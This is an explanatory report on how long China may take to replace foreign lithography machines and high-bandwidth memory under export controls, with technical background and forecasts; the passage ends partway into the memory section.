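# Which parts of the AI stack are hard to replicate, and for how long

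## What does it mean to replicate part of the AI stack, and how is the time counted?

The AI stack is the set of inputs that developers need to build and run advanced AI, from the machines that print chips to the people who train the models. No country produces all of them. Since 2019 the United States and some of its allies have used export controls to keep several of these inputs from China. Export controls are government rules that ban the sale of named goods, software or services to named countries or firms, or require a license for it. How long they delay a country or firm depends on the replacement time, which is the number of years from when it loses an input, or sets out to match it, until it reaches a stated milestone. Two people who agree on every fact about a technology can give replacement times more than ten years apart if one counts to a working machine and the other to factories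 that use it.

### From wafer to trained model

An AI chip begins as a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. A lithography machine projects a circuit pattern onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer, other machines etch the pattern and deposit new material, and the factory repeats the cycle for each layer. Shorter wavelengths print finer patterns. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light of 13.5 nanometres (EUV lithography). Older immersion DUV machines use 193-nanometre deep ultraviolet light, which passes through a layer of water. A factory with only DUV machines can still make fine features by multipatterning, or printing one layer in several passes, but this slows production and raises costs. Manufacturers give each generation of their process a node name such as "7 nm", which is a label and does not correspond to any measurement on the chip.

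The factory then cuts the wafer into dies. The logic die does the arithmetic. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends, a single logic die can reach only about 850 square millimetres, and the yield (the share of manufactured units that work) drops as dies grow because bigger dies more often contain a defect. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits next to the logic die and consists of stacks of memory dies that feed it data quickly. Both rest on an interposer, usually a piece of silicon with dense copper wiring. Joining several dies and memory stacks in this way is called advanced packaging. Nvidia's Blackwell chip, for instance, combines two large logic dies with eight HBM stacks. Server makers wire the finished packages into racks, with 72 to a rack in Nvidia's current design. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips.

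All this hardware needs software that splits a training run across the chips and keeps them from sitting idle while data travels between them. Nvidia's platform for this is CUDA, and Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has CANN. Developers also need training data, and every stage needs skilled people. Some of what these people know is tacit, meaning that they learned it by doing the work and documents do not fully convey it.

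Six inputs from this chain recur in disputes over access: lithography machines, advanced packaging, HBM, training software, data and skilled people. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV lithography machines. The Taiwanese contract manufacturer TSMC leads in advanced packaging, South Korea's SK hynix and Samsung in HBM, and Nvidia in training software. No single company holds a comparable position in data or skilled people. American developers are ahead on results. *Technological Chokepoints* (Sim, Smith and Kakkad, 2026) counts 40 leading models from the United States by 2025, against 15 from China and three from Europe, but these counts reflect chips and money as well as data and talent.

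### Four milestones

An actor that sets out to replace an input passes four milestones, usually in this order. A working prototype performs the input's function. Qualified production means a customer uses the replacement on real products. Sufficient volume means output meets the actor's own need, and parity means matching the current leader.

ASML took about 16 years to get from the start of its EUV programme to a production model, including about seven years after it shipped its first demonstration tools. *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022), a company history, dates the start of the programme to 1997. A small team began work on a prototype in 2001, and in 2006 ASML shipped two demonstration tools, one to the research centre imec in Belgium and one to a university laboratory in Albany, New York. The Albany group printed the first full-field test chips in 2008. Neither tool was fit for a factory,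 and ASML (2006) said they were for developing the infrastructure for EUV. A complete pre-production machine went to a Samsung research site in 2010, and the first production model followed in 2013.

Commercial use took another six years. An improved version of TSMC's 7 nm process entered volume production in the second quarter of 2019, and TSMC (2019) called it the first commercially available EUV technology. The 5 nm process was also in volume production by July 2020, according to TSMC's *Q2 2020 Earnings Call* (2020). Counting from 1997, EUV took nine years to reach a demonstration tool, 13 to reach a full prototype, 22 to reach the first commercial chips and 23 to reach 5 nm. Jos Benschop, who started the programme at ASML, had once predicted volume production for 2006.

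After 2006, most of the work went into raising productivity. Chipmakers pay for wafers per hour, and the light source was far too weak. It works by hitting droplets of molten tin with a laser, twice each, 50,000 times a second, and the engineers needed 250 watts of EUV light from it to process 125 wafers an hour. Nearly every material absorbs EUV, so the whole light path had to run in a vacuum, which ruled out many ordinary materials. Customers also had to work on coatings, reticles (the plates that carry the circuit pattern) and design software, and Benschop estimates that they needed one or two process generations to learn to use the machines fully. ASML's page *EUV lithography systems* reports research spending of more than €6 billion over 17 years.

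Volume came later still. In 2022 ASML was trying to raise output from about 40 EUV machines a year to about 60, and its suppliers were the main limit. Parity can't be dated here, because no other company was ahead of ASML in EUV.

Even the word "prototype" is ambiguous. Hofman uses it for the 2006 tools, while another ASML company history calls the 2010 machine the first prototype. Four years of work separate the two, so a headline about a Chinese prototype means little unless we know which kind of machine it describes.

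The same gaps appear in China's own projects. MERICS's *Semiconductors*, a dossier from a German think tank that studies China, reports that SMIC, the country's leading chip manufacturer, began testing a Chinese-built immersion DUV machine in September 2025, and that years can pass between testing and volume production. In memory, Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, found in November 2026 that Huawei was shipping HBM under its own name without identifying the supplier, while no Chinese maker yet produced HBM in volume. Treating Huawei's shipments as the end point would mean counting HBM as already replaced.

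### Coping without the input

An actor that loses access to an input can keep building AI chips for years without replicating it. The actor can change the design so that it no longer needs the input, buy the input indirectly, or use a stockpile.

Huawei does all three at once. Epoch AI's median estimate is that the company will make 1.5 million of its Ascend AI chips in 2026. Half of them, 750,000, probably use LPDDR, a slower type of memory common in phones. Huawei intends those chips for the stage when a model processes the prompt, because that stage depends less on memory speed. Another 430,000 use HBM left over from a stockpile or smuggled in during 2025, and 80,000 use more recently smuggled HBM. About 240,000, roughly one in six, contain HBM made in China. Only these count towards replacing HBM, so Huawei's total chip output, nearly double the 2025 total, is a poor measure of progress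 on replacement.

Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before the December 2024 export controls took effect. Epoch AI estimates that this is enough for one to two million Ascend chips and that it will run out in 2026. A stockpile delays a shortage and gives domestic suppliers time to develop a replacement, but it does not itself improve their ability to make one.

Indirect purchase includes more than smuggling. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a study by the American research firm Rhodium Group, lists renting computing power from foreign cloud providers and distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Both give a Chinese developer some of the benefit of chips it cannot buy. Rhodium Group judges them vulnerable to a new round of American rules. This is the practical difference between coping and replicating, since new rules cannot take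 away a working domestic industry.

Doing without a part of the stack is harder to classify, since a good enough redesign may be permanent. Multipatterning lets SMIC make chips without EUV, though with drawbacks. Huawei makes up for weak chips by linking more of them, 384 in one of its systems against 72 in Nvidia's rack, but this takes more electricity, more cabling and more difficult software. If researchers found ways to train and run models with much less memory traffic, HBM would become less of a chokepoint even if nobody had copied it, but Epoch AI points out that Nvidia would benefit from the same discovery.

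### Fixed standards and moving leaders

TSMC pioneered its 7 nm process in 2018. SMIC later made 7 nm chips for Huawei without EUV machines, and MERICS infers a lag of roughly five years. SMIC succeeded by the fixed standard of 7 nm, but TSMC had moved on to newer processes. TSMC's managers describe an industry that brings out a new generation about every two years. CEIAS's *Where China’s AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026), a summary published by a Slovak institute for Asian studies, still puts Chinese logic manufacturing three to five years behind TSMC. It puts CXMT, China's main memory maker, three to four years behind the leading memory makers.

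A lag in years can also hold steady while the difference in performance grows. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030, but it also expects the per-chip gap in raw computing power to widen from about 7 times in 2026 to about 17.5 times in 2027. If the leader's chips improve by a factor *g* every year and the follower stays *L* years behind, the leader's chips are *g*^*L* times as powerful as the follower's. This ratio grows when the leader improves faster, even if the lag stays the same. With a lag of four years, growth of 50% a year gives a ratio of about 5, and a doubling every year gives 16.

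Which measure to use depends on the concern. The fixed standard matters for a weapons programme or a dangerous capability that needs a certain amount of computing, because reaching that standard four years late delays the programme or capability by four years. In a contest for customers or for the best model, the gap with the leader, who is also advancing, matters more.

### Who counts as a determined actor

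Replacement times are meaningful only for a determined actor, one that will fund a replacement for years, even at a loss, and has the engineers, factories and customers to make the attempt credible. Most countries do not meet these conditions. Sim and colleagues consider it economically infeasible for middle powers to copy whole technology stacks, and they cite the collapse of UKCloud, a British-owned cloud provider, as a warning that even much less ambitious projects can fail.

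China is the main case because, according to Rhodium Group, it is the only nation with a credible path to a high degree of self-sufficiency across the full stack on its own. American strength, by contrast, depends on sole suppliers in Asia and Europe. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) notes that Chinese leaders wanted an "independent and controllable" chip industry for decades before the current controls. MERICS puts spending by the state's main chip fund at more than CNY 686 billion since 2014. Even leading chipmakers would struggle with a similar task. When an analyst asked TSMC in 2020 whether it could build an advanced factory with no American content within five or ten years, management answered that progress on those terms would be extremely difficult and that it was not trying.

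Comparing rival companies helps separate the delay caused by an embargo from the delay caused by the technology, which one country's experience cannot do. A firm that may buy ASML's machines, hire from its competitors and sell to the same customers faces only the technical and commercial difficulty, so if it needs many years to catch up, an embargoed actor should ordinarily need longer. Japan, for example, faced no embargo and ran national EUV programmes from around the time that ASML's began, yet ASML is still the only seller of EUV machines. The comparison can overstate an embargoed country's delay, however, because a government can indefinitely fund a product that a company would drop for losing money, and an embargo gives domestic suppliers customers who would otherwise have bought abroad.

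### When the clocks start

Four controls supply most of the starting dates.

- **30 June 2019, EUV machines.** The Dutch government had licensed the sale of one machine to a Chinese customer, reportedly SMIC, in 2018. Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* describes the American lobbying that followed, after an audit found too few American parts in the machine for Washington to block the sale itself. The licence expired unused and the Dutch did not renew it.
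- **15 May to mid-September 2020, Huawei's access to TSMC.** New American rules barred firms that use American technology from supplying Huawei. TSMC took no new orders from Huawei after 15 May, and according to Pan, in *TSMC keeps mum over Huawei licence*, shipped it nothing after 15 September.
- **7 to 21 October 2022, advanced chips and chipmaking tools for China as a whole.** The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) took effect in stages. It also required a licence for "U.S. persons" who support advanced chip production in China, so it reached skilled people as well as goods.
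- **2 December 2024, HBM.** Exporters had until 31 December to comply. The same rule added more chipmaking tools and confirmed that controls on design software extend to the keys that unlock it.

These dates are imperfect starting points. China never had an EUV machine, so the count from 2019 starts when it was refused one, and a count from its first efforts in lithography would be longer. Huawei's loss of access to TSMC was incomplete. Epoch AI cites a teardown that found TSMC-made logic dies in Huawei's leading AI chip of 2025.

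Governments also change export controls over time. Washington widened its chip and tool rules in October 2023, then partly loosened them on 13 January 2026. Geopolitical Monitor's *US Export Controls and China’s Good Enough AI Stack* recounts that it then began to consider exports of Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips case by case instead of presuming refusal. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, may soon set another deadline. EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026) describes how the bill would target immersion DUV machines and the support of equipment already in China, and give allies 150 days to align their own rules. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) reported that, at the start of December 2026, Germany, France and three other EU states backed the Netherlands in opposing it.

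## How long does it take to replace ASML's lithography machines?

China will probably need until the early or middle 2030s to equip large-scale 7 nm production with its own immersion DUV machines. For EUV machines and 5 nm chips, it will probably need until the late 2030s or early 2040s. Both estimates are based mainly on how long ASML took. In July 2026, a Chinese company was reported to have started producing immersion machines, which makes the early end of the DUV range more plausible, but the company plans to make only about five in the first year.

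### How a scanner prints a pattern

Modern lithography machines are scanners. Light falls on the reticle, and a set of lenses or mirrors shrinks the image of the circuit to a quarter of its size and focuses it on the wafer. The light covers only a narrow strip of the pattern at a time, so the machine sweeps the reticle and the wafer past it in opposite directions, then moves on to the next part of the wafer. ASML's flagship immersion machine processes 330 wafers an hour, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026). Each layer must also line up with the layers beneath it. The alignment error, called overlay, is 2.5 nanometres on the same machine.

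A short formula gives the smallest feature that a scanner can print in one exposure:

smallest feature = *k*₁ × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. It cannot exceed 1 in air, so immersion machines use water to raise it. The factor *k*₁ covers everything else, such as the coating and the design of the reticle, and it cannot go below 0.25 in a single exposure. With a realistic *k*₁ of 0.3, an immersion DUV machine (193 nm, aperture 1.35) prints features of about 43 nm, and an EUV machine (13.5 nm, aperture 0.33) prints features of about 12 nm.

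The wires in a 28 nm chip are about 45 nm wide, so an immersion machine can print them in one pass. The tightest wires in a 7 nm chip are about 20 nm wide, so the factory has to use multipatterning, which takes several passes. Each extra pass adds overlay error, meaning misalignment with the patterns already printed. An immersion machine that prints good 28 nm chips may therefore be useless for 7 nm.

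### Why EUV is harder

EUV light makes most multipatterning unnecessary, but ASML had to replace nearly everything else in the machine to use it. TrendForce (2025), a Taiwanese market research firm, says the light source, optics, reticle and exposure environment all differ from those of a DUV machine. Each took around ten years of research and gradual improvement.

In a DUV machine, a laser supplies the light directly. No laser that fits into a factory machine emits enough light at the EUV wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, so ASML uses a laser to heat tin droplets into a plasma that emits EUV light. The plasma reaches about 200,000 degrees Celsius, according to Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025), and throws off debris that can dirty the mirror collecting the light.

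Glass absorbs EUV, so the machine uses mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror has dozens of very thin coatings, and Zeiss, the German company that makes them for ASML, takes months to produce one. Even a very good EUV mirror reflects only about 70% of the light, so less than 3% remains after ten reflections (0.7^10 ≈ 0.028). Because these losses compound, a newcomer whose mirrors reflected 65% would get less than half as much light through ten of them as ASML does, and would need a source more than twice as strong to print at the same speed.

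An EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, a June 2026 study by AI Futures Project and The Substrate, two groups that write about AI. ASML owns 24.9% of the Zeiss subsidiary that makes its optics and works only for ASML. In 2013 it bought Cymer, which made its light sources. Its contracts forbid core suppliers to sell EUV components to anyone else. ASML could start from firms that already led the world in optics and lasers, whereas China has to build up equivalents of those firms at the same time as the machine itself.

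### The records of ASML and Nikon

Commercial development of EUV began in 1997 with a consortium called EUV LLC, which ASML joined in 1999. The first 5 nm chips made with EUV came in 2020, 23 years after development began. Some of that time went into approaches that failed, which a follower can skip. For example, ASML tried xenon as the plasma material before settling on tin.

Immersion DUV took even longer if we count from the first DUV machine of any kind, which Japan's Nikon delivered to chip factories for research in 1988. ASML shipped its first commercial DUV machine in 1991, its first 193-nanometre machine in 1998 and its first immersion machine in 2004. The NXT:1980Di, which can produce 7 nm chips, followed in 2015, and TSMC began making 7 nm chips commercially in 2018.

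Nikon faced no embargo and had a DUV machine three years before ASML did, but by 2024 it had only 1.3% of the immersion market, against ASML's 98.7%. Nikon and Canon also tried to develop EUV machines, but neither built one that could print commercial wafers reliably and at scale. Nikon's record in immersion is less discouraging for China than it looks, because Nikon did build immersion scanners that factories used. It lost customers who were free to choose ASML, and a Chinese factory under an embargo may not have that choice. Nikon's decline is therefore evidence of how hard it is to match ASML, but a poor guide to how long it takes to reach qualified production.

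### China's immersion machines

China began working on lithography long before the export controls. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) started in 2002 under a state programme to build a "dry" 193-nanometre machine, one without the layer of water. It fell well short, and the government began a new programme in 2008. In the early 2010s SMEE had brief success with a simpler DUV machine, which brought in about $50 million before the company dropped it for lack of interest.

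SMEE built a prototype of a dry 193-nanometre machine, the SSA600, in 2011. Tom's Hardware describes it as in mass production by May 2025, while AI Futures Project and The Substrate find negligible sales. The machine belongs to the 90 nm class, so the disagreement matters little for AI chips. In December 2023 an SMEE shareholder announced online that the company had developed a 28 nm machine, then promptly deleted the post. Two years later SMEE won a government contract worth about $16 million for a scanner with a resolution of only 110 nm. Most of the SMEE machines that factories adopted were for packaging, and in 2025 SMEE moved that business into a separate company. As far as outsiders can tell, SMEE had still never sold an immersion scanner after 23 years of state support.

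Yuliangsheng has moved faster. It dates from 2022 and came out of SiCarrier, an equipment maker with reported ties to Huawei, although Huawei denies any affiliation. SMIC began testing Yuliangsheng's machine in September 2025. The Financial Times compared the machine to ASML's NXT:1950i, which came to market in 2008. According to Tom's Hardware, Yuliangsheng had reportedly delivered three machines for testing by late 2025 and aimed to have them on production lines from 2027.

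Huawei now also coordinates the Chinese effort, which previously lacked a coordinator. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Huawei invests in lithography suppliers, helps them place their machines in Chinese factories and tests the Yuliangsheng scanner on its own lines. This support may matter as much as the scanner's design, because engineers find a scanner's faults by running real wafers on it, and Chinese chipmakers had avoided domestic scanners for as long as they could buy from ASML. In 2023 a Chinese executive told the Financial Times that no chipmaker had ever dared to use one in its factory.

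On 27 July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai was manufacturing immersion machines. A Reuters report the next day, carried in The Straits Times as *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. Two state shareholders set up Aishengna in August 2023 with 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion), and it has taken in teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE. It plans to build about five machines in 2026 and about 20 in 2027. The first are to go to SMIC, the contract manufacturer Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported on 30 July that Aishengna had already delivered all five of the machines planned for 2026,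 while The Information's sources expected delivery at some point in 2026.

ASML deploys about 130 immersion machines in a typical year. Aishengna's plans amount to about 4% of that in 2026 and 15% in 2027. China imported about 180 DUV machines of all kinds from 2021 to 2024, or 45 a year, so even 20 domestic machines a year would replace less than half of them.

The machine is also not fully Chinese. Tom's Hardware reports that many critical components still come from Japan and that supplier delays have held output to five machines. The Financial Times found that the Yuliangsheng scanner uses projection lenses from Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. If those lenses come from old ASML machines, each new Chinese scanner uses up an old ASML one, so production cannot grow for long. Factories also need photoresist, a light-sensitive coating. Chinese suppliers hold less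 than 1% of the market for the immersion type, according to *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026).

The Aishengna machine reportedly prints 28 nm-class chips in a single exposure and can reach 7 nm with multipatterning. Nobody has published how many wafers an hour it can process or how large its overlay error is, and without the overlay figure outsiders cannot check the 7 nm claim. JP Morgan analysts wrote on 28 July that making a handful of immersion machines differs from making machines fit for high-volume manufacturing, which have to maintain their yield, overlay and speed over thousands of wafer runs.

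### The EUV prototype

Reuters reported in December 2025 that engineers in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. The prototype fills nearly an entire factory floor, while ASML's machine is about the size of a school bus. Its builders had failed to match ASML's dimensions and enlarged it to get more power. The prototype generates EUV light but had made no working chips when Reuters published its report. By August 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, it still had not exposed a wafer.

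The Chinese government runs the project, and Huawei coordinates thousands of engineers across companies and state institutes. The builders, among them former ASML employees, took parts from older ASML machines and bought others secondhand, sometimes through intermediaries who hid the final buyer. They also used export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates take components apart and reassemble them to learn how they work. The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic.

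Optics are the main reason the prototype trails ASML's machines. The Changchun Institute of Optics, Fine Mechanics and Physics made the prototype operational by finding a way to bring EUV light into its optical system, but the optics still need much refinement. The researchers have been unable to get mirrors like Zeiss's.

More is public about the light source, which several Chinese groups are working on. ASML's production sources deliver roughly 600 watts. Zhao Yongpeng's group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts with a different method, which supplies part of the heat with a laser and the rest with a high-voltage discharge. TrendForce (2025) explains that this spares the electrodes, which overheat and corrode when the discharge supplies all the heat, but that the method still has trouble matching ASML's in performance and reliability. Lin Nan, who once headed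 light-source technology at ASML, leads a team in Shanghai that fires a solid-state laser at tin. The team converts 3.42% of the laser's energy into EUV light, while a commercial source needs to convert roughly 5.5%.

The newest entrant is Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up that presented a 15-watt EUV light source in October 2026 and says that 90% of the source's components are Chinese. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, estimates that the source is three to five years from mass production, with power and long-term stability as the main obstacles. ASML needed 250 watts to process 125 wafers an hour. If speed rises in proportion to power and the machine's optics are as good as ASML's, a 100-watt source would allow about 50 wafers an hour and a 15-watt source seven or eight. These figures are rough because a source's reported power depends on whether engineers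 measure it at the plasma or where the light enters the scanner.

Even a 600-watt light source would not be enough by itself. Jeff Koch, an analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis who used to work at ASML, told Reuters that meaningful progress would also require the source to be reliable and not contaminate the machine too much. Koch thinks Chinese EUV is technically feasible and only its timing is uncertain.

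Announcements from China are a weak guide to that date. In March 2025 Chinese media spread a claim that Huawei would start trial production with EUV that year and mass production in 2026, but no primary source confirmed it. WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026) reported that Richard Yu, who heads Huawei's consumer business, confirmed in October 2026 that China is developing its own EUV lithography, but by then the existence of the effort was not in doubt. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, told Jo in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (2026) that a South Korean company, Esol, could also truthfully say it had built an EUV source and printed a pattern with it, and that this would mean little for commercial production. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University also told Jo that state-funded projects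 in China are under pressure to show results and can attract money by publicising prototypes.

China could also try to produce EUV light with a particle accelerator. Researchers at Tsinghua University want to use one with a ring 100 to 150 metres around, and have reportedly received money for a test site. A strong accelerator source would solve the power problem, but not the problems with the mirrors, alignment and photoresist.

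### A forecast from ASML's dates

AI Futures Project and The Substrate asked when China would reach two milestones: large-scale commercial use of domestic immersion DUV machines capable of 7 nm, and the same for domestic EUV machines capable of 5 nm. Their method is to measure how long the original development took and add that time to a Chinese starting point:

forecast year = Chinese starting year + (year of the original success − year of the original start)

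The method has two versions, each with an early and a late variant. The industry-level version starts from the first serious efforts in each place. The product-level version starts from the ASML machine that most resembles China's best current one.

| Forecast | Original development | Chinese starting point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV, industry level, early | First DUV machine 1988, 7 nm chips 2018: 30 years | SMEE's founding, 2002 | 2032 |
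| Immersion DUV, industry level, late | ASML's first DUV machine 1991, 7 nm chips 2018: 27 years | SMEE's first comparable machine, 2011 | 2038 |
| Immersion DUV, product level, early | 2007 machines to NXT:1980Di in 2015: 8 years | Yuliangsheng prototype, 2025 | 2033 |
| Immersion DUV, product level, late | 2007 machines to 7 nm chips in 2018: 11 years | Yuliangsheng prototype, 2025 | 2036 |
| EUV, industry level, early | First commercial effort 1997, 5 nm chips 2020: 23 years | "Made in China 2025" plan, 2015 | 2038 |
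| EUV, industry level, late | The same 23 years | Start of serious Chinese work, 2021 | 2044 |
| EUV, product level, early | 2008 demonstration tool to 5 nm chips in 2020: 12 years | Shenzhen prototype, 2025 | 2037 |
| EUV, product level, late | 2006 demonstration tool to 5 nm chips in 2020: 14 years | Shenzhen prototype, 2025 | 2039 |

The full ranges for when China would replace ASML's machines are 2032 to 2038 for immersion DUV and 2037 to 2044 for EUV. The midpoints are around 2035 for immersion DUV and, for EUV, 2041 at the industry level and 2038 at the product level. Counted from 2019, when the Netherlands let the export licence lapse, replacing EUV would take China 18 to 25 years.

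These ranges show how much the forecast changes with the starting dates. They are not probabilities, and they rest almost entirely on one company's experience. The product-level dates also depend on matching Chinese machines that outsiders have never examined to older ASML models. If the Financial Times is right that the immersion machine resembles a 2008 model rather than a 2007 one, its forecast becomes only one year earlier. The EUV match looks generous to China, because the demonstration tool in Albany printed full-field test chips in 2008 and the Shenzhen prototype has printed nothing. 2006 is therefore the better comparison, which makes 2039 the better product-level date.

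A more serious problem with the immersion forecast is that part of the 27 or 30 years was time in which nobody yet wanted 7 nm chips. TSMC started 7 nm production in 2018 largely because the industry had by then worked through all the earlier generations. A follower with a fixed target does not have to wait for the market in the same way, so ASML's dates probably overstate how long immersion DUV takes to copy. The EUV forecast deserves more trust, because chipmakers wanted EUV machines years before ASML could make them work, and the 23 years are therefore a much better measure of how difficult the technology is.

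The forecasters treat their dates as a starting point and list reasons the real ones could be earlier or later. China could go faster because it can copy a documented design, steal trade secrets and hire people who have done the work. Its engineers will also have AI tools that ASML's lacked. The state funds the work without expecting a quick profit, and its main chip fund has about $48 billion to deploy in its current phase, with lithography as a stated target. But China's suppliers and chipmakers have less experience than the firms ASML worked with. TSMC, Intel and Samsung were at the frontier of manufacturing and invested in ASML, and their engineers could tell whether the scanner or another step had caused a bad wafer. SMIC has fewer advanced wafers to spare for such tests and lower yields on them. Export controls on other equipment, such as etching and measuring machines, also make it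 harder to test a scanner at 5 nm. A delay in one component can hold up the whole machine or its use in production, and China has barely begun research on photoresist for EUV.

### What other forecasters expect

Analysts at the Swiss bank UBS are more optimistic about immersion DUV. They expect China to reach high-volume production within two to five years (2028 to 2031) and consider a Chinese EUV machine unlikely within the next decade, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). UBS relied on patents for light sources and lasers, and judged China to be about where ASML was in 2004, some 15 years before ASML mass-produced EUV machines. The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade* concludes that the Dutch licence requirement for immersion machines may stop being effective long before China has EUV.

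Fifteen years from 2026 is 2041, which falls inside the EUV range above. Both estimates assume that China will move at ASML's pace, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Patents are also an indirect measure, because a company can file them years before a product works. The two forecasts for immersion DUV differ partly because they use different milestones. A factory could use Chinese scanners in volume for 28 nm chips by 2030 and still be unable to make 7 nm chips on them profitably.

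Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that by 2030 China would have DUV machines made entirely from domestic parts, along with "pre-commercial" EUV machines. The DUV forecast is bold, given the Japanese components and German lenses in today's machines. ASML had EUV machines that could be called pre-commercial from 2006 until 2019, so even if China has one in 2030, commercial production might not start until well into the 2040s.

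ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in 2024 that China was 10 to 15 years behind, according to Shilov in *ASML CEO says China is 10 to 15 years behind*. In April 2025, he spoke of "many, many years" for EUV. China would reach ASML's 2024 level between 2034 and 2039 only if it progressed as fast as ASML did.

The wording of a question can change a forecast by years. The forecasting site Metaculus asks when China will make a "fully functional" EUV machine, which a single prototype might satisfy. RAND's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* compared a Delphi panel, in which experts give estimates, see each other's reasoning and revise, with a large crowd of forecasters. Both groups estimated whether China would be able to produce advanced lithography equipment by 2026 and by 2030. They named similar factors, and the Delphi panel, which stressed how little time was left, did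 slightly better, according to a summary by ThinkTankWeekly (2026). The 2030 question is still open, so the result supports caution about very early dates but doesn't show whether 2035 or 2040 is the better guess.

### Does the July 2026 news refute the forecast?

The news of Aishengna's production start concerned a different milestone from a forecast made barely a month earlier. ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) nevertheless presented the news as a blow to that forecast. Investors seemed to agree, and ASML lost about $44 billion in market value.

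China already had a working prototype of an immersion machine in 2025, and the forecasters used it as their starting point. They equated it with ASML's machines of 2007 and expected a Yuliangsheng machine of 2027 to resemble the NXT:1950i, which ASML shipped in 2009. Aishengna's first machines are going to factories for validation in 2026, and the goal for regular use was already 2027, which closely fits the forecasters' timetable for qualified production. If a customer makes real products on these machines in 2027 or 2028, that would confirm the forecast's assumptions.

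Sufficient volume is further off. If Aishengna does build 20 machines in 2027 and then doubles its output every year, it would pass ASML's present rate only in 2030, when it would make 160. That would be very fast growth. ASML was still making only about 40 EUV machines a year in 2022, nine years after its first production model, because its suppliers could not keep up. Aishengna already has trouble with suppliers at five machines. Parity is even further off, since Aishengna's design resembles an ASML model from 2008.

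Chinese insiders are aiming for similar dates. In an article on the five-year plan that runs to 2030, leading Chinese chip researchers and executives proposed a self-controlled production system at 28 nm, stable production at 14 nm, and only trial operation of a fully domestic line at 7 nm. If China met these goals on time, large-scale 7 nm production on domestic machines would follow in the early 2030s.

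The news does weaken one of the forecasters' arguments for later dates, which was that Chinese chipmakers might refuse inferior scanners and so deprive the toolmakers of the practice they need. Three large chipmakers are now due to take them. Since the end of 2025, chipmakers have also had to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from domestic suppliers, which guarantees Aishengna customers almost regardless of quality. Domestic suppliers are still furthest behind in lithography, where they supplied 18% of the equipment in 2025, mostly for older chips and packaging, compared with more than 40% for etching and deposition. The assured demand, together with the time that ASML spent waiting for demand, is a good reason to prefer 2032 or 2033 to 2038 for immersion DUV.

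The Aishengna news does not justify earlier dates for EUV. Some skills from building immersion machines carry over, especially in moving and aligning the wafer, but those machines have nothing comparable to EUV's tin plasma, mirrors and vacuum. Experts who spoke to Jo in October 2026, three months after the news, still doubted that China could develop a viable EUV machine within ten years.

Tom's Hardware suggests three developments to watch: production wafers from an Aishengna machine with published speed and yield, deliveries close to the planned 20 in 2027, and the first wafer exposed on the Shenzhen prototype before 2028. The first two would strengthen the case for an early DUV date, but only large-scale 7 nm production on Chinese scanners before 2032 would prove the DUV forecast wrong. A wafer from the Shenzhen prototype in 2027 would put China roughly where ASML was in 2008. At ASML's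 pace, commercial 5 nm chips would take another 12 years.

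## How long does it take to replace foreign high-bandwidth memory?

China will probably replace foreign HBM long before it replaces ASML's machines. Chinese chip designers are already testing domestic HBM3E, the generation of memory in Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and could sell products with it in 2027. Domestic output probably won't meet China's needs until around 2030, and Chinese HBM probably won't match the best Korean memory before the mid-2030s. The main obstacle is yield. CXMT, the Chinese company closest to making HBM in volume, reportedly has to discard or rework most of what it produces.

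### How a stack works

Manufacturers build HBM from DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers and phones. A typical stack has eight or 12 DRAM dies on top of a base die, which passes data between them and the processor. The factory etches vertical holes through each memory wafer and fills them with copper to form through-silicon vias (TSVs), which carry data and power between layers. It then thins the wafer to about 50 micrometres, cuts it into dies, stacks them and joins the layers with tiny solder bumps. A newer method, hybrid bonding, joins copper directly to copper and fits far more connections into the same area.

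AI chips need HBM because they calculate much faster than ordinary memory can supply them with data. When a language model writes an answer, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again for each new token (a word or part of one). Suppose the parameters take up 100 gigabytes. The version of Huawei's Ascend 950 with HBM can read 4 terabytes a second, so it could add at most 40 tokens a second to any one answer. The version without HBM reads 1.6 terabytes a second, which lowers the limit to 16 tokens.

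A stack's bandwidth depends on how many data wires connect it to the processor and how fast each wire runs:

bandwidth in bytes = number of data wires × bits per second on each wire / 8

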